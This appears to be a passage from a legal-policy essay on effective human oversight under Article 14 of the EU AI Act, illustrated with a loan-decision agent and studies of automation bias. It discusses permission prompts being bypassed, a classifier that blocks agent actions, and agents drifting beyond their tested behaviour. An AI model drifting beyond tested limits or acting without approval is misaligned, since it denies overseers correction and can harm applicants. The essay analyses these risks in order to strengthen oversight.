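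The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users mostly wanted to get their software written. Oversight under Article 14 is supposed to protect other people's health, safety and rights, and a loan officer who interrupts an agent for being slow does not protect the applicants. Programmers can also test an agent's output, and Anthropic recognises that this may be much harder in law, medicine or finance.

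Later figures from the company suggest that people review plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so we would expect a high approval rate, and users may have rejected many plans simply because they preferred a different approach. Still, a plan gives the reviewer one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones, and it comes before the agent has done anything. A bank could have an officer approve the agent's plan for handling an unusual application.

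Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Claude Code's subscription plans have started in a mode where a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A provider of a high-risk system could include such a classifier among its oversight measures but could not rely on it alone, because Article 14(1) requires oversight by natural persons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a company depends on.

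Anthropic concludes from its February study that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would profit from lighter rules, and its data cover only its own products. But the conclusion is consistent with Article 14, which generally does not prescribe a method of oversight.

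### Designing oversight before anyone uses the system

Users of the same product gave it very different amounts of freedom. Anthropic therefore describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" and says it also depends on the product's design and how people supervise it. Villalobos-Quesada made a similar point about the Act's definition of AI. This is a problem for the software firm, because Article 14(3) requires it to identify the oversight measures before it sells the agent, when it doesn't yet know how much freedom each bank will allow.

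Article 14(3) helps a little, because it mentions the "context of use" separately from the level of autonomy. A sensible reading is that the firm must consider the highest level of autonomy its settings allow, and then the conditions in which banks are likely to use the agent. If the agent can send refusals without approval, the firm has to design oversight for that, even if the setting is off when the bank receives the agent.

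Under Article 14(2), oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it would be a weak defence for the firm to say that it supplied a safe default and that any bank that changed it did so at its own risk. According to Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that bypassed permission prompts. Given those figures, it would be hard for a provider to claim that it could not foresee users turning off approvals.

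The firm can deal with this by leaving out the riskiest settings. It can also tie each setting to its own measures. For example, the bank might be able to turn off approval for small loans only after naming someone to inspect a sample of the decisions each week. The instructions for use would then specify the duties for each setting, and the bank would have to carry out those for the setting it chose.

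A bank's position is less certain when it writes its own detailed agenda for the agent. Baum and colleagues suggest that this could be part of the bank's duties as a deployer under Article 26, but they leave open whether it might count as a substantial modification, which would make the bank a provider. It probably would not count as one if the firm had planned for customers to write agendas and had assessed the agent on that basis. Otherwise, a bank that tried to supervise its agent more carefully would take on the heavier role of provider.

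Agents can also change after the sale without anyone changing their settings. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that chooses between tools the provider has listed and tested is behaving as planned, but continued training on customers' data in a way the provider did not assess may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent builds up a memory over months or finds new ways to combine its tools. They recommend that providers regularly record the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with what they originally tested, and reassess it if the difference becomes too large.

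### When effective oversight is impossible

A provider may not sell a system for a high-risk use if people cannot oversee it effectively. Article 14(1) makes no exception for systems that are too fast, too complex or too expensive to oversee, so a firm can't excuse a lack of oversight by pointing to the features that make its agent valuable. Gardhouse and colleagues are right, though, that oversight can be burdensome enough to remove much of the reason for using an agent.

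The article requires a provider to build measures into the system only "when technically feasible", but a provider that can't build one in still has to find one that the bank can carry out. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies what the system must enable its overseers to do. A firm could reasonably use it to choose the cheaper of two measures that both work, but it would be strange to use it to justify having none that works, especially as Article 14(3) requires stronger measures when risk and autonomy increase.

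Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that a provider can't lawfully place a high-risk agent on the EU market if it can't trace drift in the agent's behaviour, because it can't show that the agent still meets the requirements. They describe this as current law, but they were writing in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will apply to a loan agent from 2 December 2027.

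Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should defer high-risk uses of agents until agents can meet the paper's three conditions, and they think current evidence suggests that agents do not yet meet them. They are more cautious about the law, and leave open whether using such an agent would also breach Article 14, because what is commensurate depends on the case. That caution is justified for the paper's own conditions, which are stricter than anything in the Act, so a court could find that simpler measures were enough for a particular agent. A court would have much less room to reach that conclusion once it had found that people could not effectively oversee the agent at all.

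One objection to this rule is that it could make applicants worse off. Suppose the agent wrongly refused 3% of good borrowers, while the bank's officers wrongly refused 6%. Keeping the agent off the market would then lead to more wrongful refusals. The Act has no exemption for systems that outperform people. One reason, besides caution, is that the 3% is a past average. Without oversight, the bank might not notice if the rate rose to 10% after an update, or if nearly all the mistakes affected one group. Still, keeping a more accurate agent off the market harms some applicants, and that harm will grow as agents improve.

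Instead of selling the agent as it is or abandoning it, the firm could also make it less autonomous, add a delay before its decisions take effect, or remove its ability to take irreversible actions. It could let the agent collect and check the documents but return the lending decision to an officer, who would again have 400 files a day to read. If the problem appears only after the agent is in use, the bank has its own duty to suspend a risky system, even if it has already dismissed the staff who did the work.

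## Whether overseers catch errors, and how compliance can be tested

A provider may sell a high-risk system only if people can oversee it effectively, so somebody has to test whether they can. An inspector can check part of this in the product, for example by pressing "reject" in a loan-scoring tool and confirming that no loan offer goes out. But nobody can tell from the software whether a loan officer will notice a bad score, so a tester also has to watch officers at work and know which scores were bad.

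### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well people pick out a signal, such as a tumour on a scan, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is an error in the system's output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and confirming it is a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false alarm. Confirming a correct output is a correct rejection, because the overseer rightly rejects the idea that something is wrong.

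Suppose the loan tool gives wrong advice on 5% of the bank's 400 daily files. The officer catches half of these errors but also overrides 4% of the correct advice.

| | Wrong advice (20 files) | Correct advice (380 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides | 10 hits | About 15 false alarms |
| Officer confirms | 10 misses | About 365 correct rejections |

The bank would make 20 wrong decisions without the officer, but makes about 25 with the officer, because 10 errors remain and the officer adds 15. The officer catches half the errors but still increases the total, since there is 19 times as much correct advice as wrong advice. To avoid increasing it, the officer would have to override no more than 2.6% of the correct advice.

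Langer, Baum and Schlicker distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can detect errors, from their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence. We can think of response bias as a threshold. A common measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors the officer catches, F is the share of correct advice they override, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. In this example, d′ is 0 − (−1.75) = 1.75. An officer who overrode advice at random would score 0.

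The same officer can get different results by moving the threshold. If they demanded stronger evidence before overriding, and overrode only 1% of the correct advice, the standard version of the model predicts that they would catch about 28% of the errors. That would leave 14 errors and add 4, for a total of 18. If they became more suspicious and overrode 10% of the correct advice, they would catch 68% of the errors but add 38, for a total of 44. No threshold gets the total much below 18. To do better, the officer needs more sensitivity, which might come from clearer reasons on the screen, more time or better training.

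A warning not to trust the score too much, which is the easiest way to address automation bias, may lower the officer's threshold for overriding the score without helping them tell good scores from bad ones. They would then catch more errors but also override more correct scores.

The totals count all wrong decisions equally, but some may be worse than others. If the officer's ten hits saved reliable borrowers from refusal, and most of the false alarms were loans the bank should not have made, the bank would lose money but fewer applicants would be unjustly refused. Article 14 is about people's health, safety and rights, so the officer might do better by its standard despite the higher total. A tester should decide how to weigh the errors before seeing the results.

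A low override rate proves nothing by itself. In each of the following cases the officer overrides 4 files out of 400, or 1%.

| Situation | Wrong advice | Hits | False alarms | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, excellent officer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker tool, officer who misses most errors | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Weaker tool, officer who overrides the wrong files | 20 | 0 | 4 | 24 |

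A regulator who saw only the 1% figure could not tell these officers apart. Logs of both the tool's proposals and the officers' decisions are useful, but someone still has to establish which proposals were wrong. Unfairness is harder to establish because the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out.

### How often people accept wrong advice

The best-known older result comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers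 were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

More recent results look milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, so the paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

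The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammography figures, because it is a share of all assessments made with AI, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong. If the rate is calculated over all assessments, an officer who confirmed all 20 wrong recommendations in 400 files would have an automation bias rate of at most 5%, despite missing every error. A firm that reports a low rate should therefore also state whether it is a share of all cases or only of those with wrong advice.

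In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) mainly studied what makes people accept errors. They asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them and so knew which were wrong. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged an error. This extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

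The same may happen at a bank that makes officers write a page of reasons for each override. Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. Sceptics detected more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply flagging everything. A bank could consider this when choosing overseers, although the study's task, copying figures from a table, is much simpler than judging a borrower.

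People may also be bad at knowing how well they oversee a system. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that caused no obvious failure. Participants were often very confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The researchers therefore distinguish between how well people think they are overseeing, what they do to oversee, and whether it works. A bank that only asks its officers whether they feel in control learns only how well they think they are overseeing.

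Results outside the laboratory can differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, which is evidence against direct copying. But this does not show that the doctors were good at catching the chatbot's mistakes, because they may have ignored it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about how people oversee systems in their normal work.

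### Whether adding a person improves the result

An overseer who misses many errors could still be worth having if they improve the final decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Wilson and colleagues note that the losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something showed gains.

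Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. They found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. But the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35.

The bank could quote either number, but they measure different things. The 0.53 suggests that a tool can help an officer. To learn whether an officer improves a tool, we need to know how the tool performs alone, and only 171 of the comparisons measured that. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one bank. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

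In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a hospital tool that is right in 90% of cases, while its doctors are right in 80%. The doctors might struggle to know when to overrule it. The best answer is that they may have information the tool lacks. Similarly, a loan officer may phone an applicant and learn that a missed payment was the employer's fault. The officer can then correct the model's score, even if the model is usually more accurate. An officer who only rechecks the same figures probably can't.

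An officer who slightly lowers average accuracy might also prevent the few mistakes that do the most damage, which is closer to what Article 14 is about. The meta-analyses can't show whether this happens, because they put speed, accuracy and quality on a common scale that doesn't measure how serious an error is. But they do give a provider good reason to test its own oversight instead of assuming that a second opinion helps.

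### Whether professionals correct discriminatory advice

The closest experiment to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first asked 528 people to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained "generic" AI models, which used gender and nationality, and "fair" models, which did not, to predict how the applicants had performed.

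Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some received advice from a fair model, some received advice from a generic model, and some received none. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

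The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory generic model, which favoured men, than the fair one. They tended to favour women when working without AI, but discriminated against women when using the generic model. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared, but bias by nationality remained.

But the professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of effective oversight than a low one. People can disagree with a tool in nearly half of all cases and still pass on its bias, because a small, consistent influence adds up over thousands of decisions.

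Other experiments have found much stronger effects. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people chose equally across groups without AI, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for people who see one pair of applicants at a time. The experiment is weaker evidence about a trained overseer whose job is to protect applicants, because its participants earned money by picking good performers. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which a bank can supply.

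### Does a weak safeguard make matters worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules on human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his objection that such rules depend on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules make flawed algorithms look legitimate without improving them, and an agency that adopts one can avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the employee who reviews it.

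According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. People may assume that this human can explain or change a decision, even when neither is true. An applicant who sees an officer's name on a refusal letter may be less inclined to complain about the AI's score.

The best reply to Green is that the AI Act requires oversight to be *effective*, as Laux and Ruschemeier emphasise, and not just for a person to be present. EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly describes effective oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The Act's other requirements still apply, whoever reviews the outputs.

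This answers the charge that a signature is enough to comply with the law, but not Green's factual point. If loan officers can't catch the tool's errors, the requirement that it can be "effectively" overseen should keep it off the market. But that will happen only if somebody tests whether the officers can catch them. The provider of a credit-scoring tool normally assesses its own compliance before sale, and it has little reason to look for evidence that oversight of the tool fails. Whether Green is right about the AI Act will therefore depend largely on how authorities test compliance.

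### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and trained them adequately, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, and an auditor can use the same list for many companies. But the officer who turned 20 wrong decisions into 25 could pass every item.

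It is also hard to know where a checklist should end. An auditor could add the overseer's qualifications, shift length and dozens of other working conditions. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if a company justifies it afterwards as the best available option.

The alternative is to test whether oversight works. Overseers might monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which bad outputs they detect and whether they override the right ones. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving half the overseers a list of reasons and the other half a chart. Such studies need people who know how to run them, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, since a model update or a change of staff could make the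 old result useless.

Experiments also need many files. If officers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, a tester needs nearly 400 errors. At the loan tool's error rate of 5%, that means almost 8,000 files, or 20 days of the bank's applications. Planting errors more densely would reduce the number of files, but people tend to spot frequent errors better than rare ones, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

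Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, and to use checklists for conditions that an auditor can verify directly, such as whether the stop button works.

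Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing a possible "gold standard" for automation bias but expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system. As a less burdensome option, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified and that is updated as the research changes. Given Beck and colleagues' experiment, the checklist might cover how much extra work an officer must do to reject a score, which is more useful to check than whether the officer has read a warning.

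### What the firm and the bank can each test

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide what to measure. It defines effective oversight by its results, as a reduction in the frequency and severity of harm, and distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection requires the person to find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone.

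The Act does not require synergy in this sense, and the meta-analyses suggest that few companies would achieve it. But a test that measured only error detection would be too easy, since an officer could pass it by overriding everything. A provider should at least have to count false alarms and show that oversight reduces harm overall.

Gaube and colleagues also list five conditions that people need in order to meet this aim. The tests in the table are examples for the loan tool.

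| Condition | A possible test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Check whether the screen shows the evidence of known errors | The firm, before sale |
| Overseers notice it | Plant errors in trial files and count hits and false alarms | The firm with trial users, the bank with its own staff |
| They interpret it correctly | Ask officers to explain why a score is high or low | The firm with trial users, the bank with its own staff |
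| They are able and willing to act | Compare the doubts officers report in confidence with their overrides | The bank |
| Intervention is practical | Time an override and rehearse a shutdown | The firm for the controls, the bank for the consequences |

Before the sale, the firm can recruit experienced loan officers, give them the training described in its instructions and test whether they catch planted errors. The test should include the heaviest workload the instructions allow, because officers who catch errors when they review 20 files a day may miss them when they review 60. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but neither Article 9 nor Article 14 specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch.

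Only the bank can find out whether a manager there will criticise officers who reject too many scores, and it also has to check whether its officers perform as well as those in the firm's trial. The "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends would help, but the officers would know they were in a test environment and might take more care than usual.

To learn about normal work, the bank could have a second officer reassess one real file in twenty without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. Those 20 files a day would include about one wrong recommendation. After five months the bank would have about 100 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate the share that officers catch to within roughly ten percentage points. The second officer can also be wrong, so a third person should examine any file on which the two officers disagree.

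If the bank finds that its officers add more errors than they remove, it can't simply take them off the job, because Article 26 still requires it to assign competent overseers. It could tell them to override the tool only when they can cite specific evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income. It should also send the results to the firm, which may have sold the same tool to other banks.
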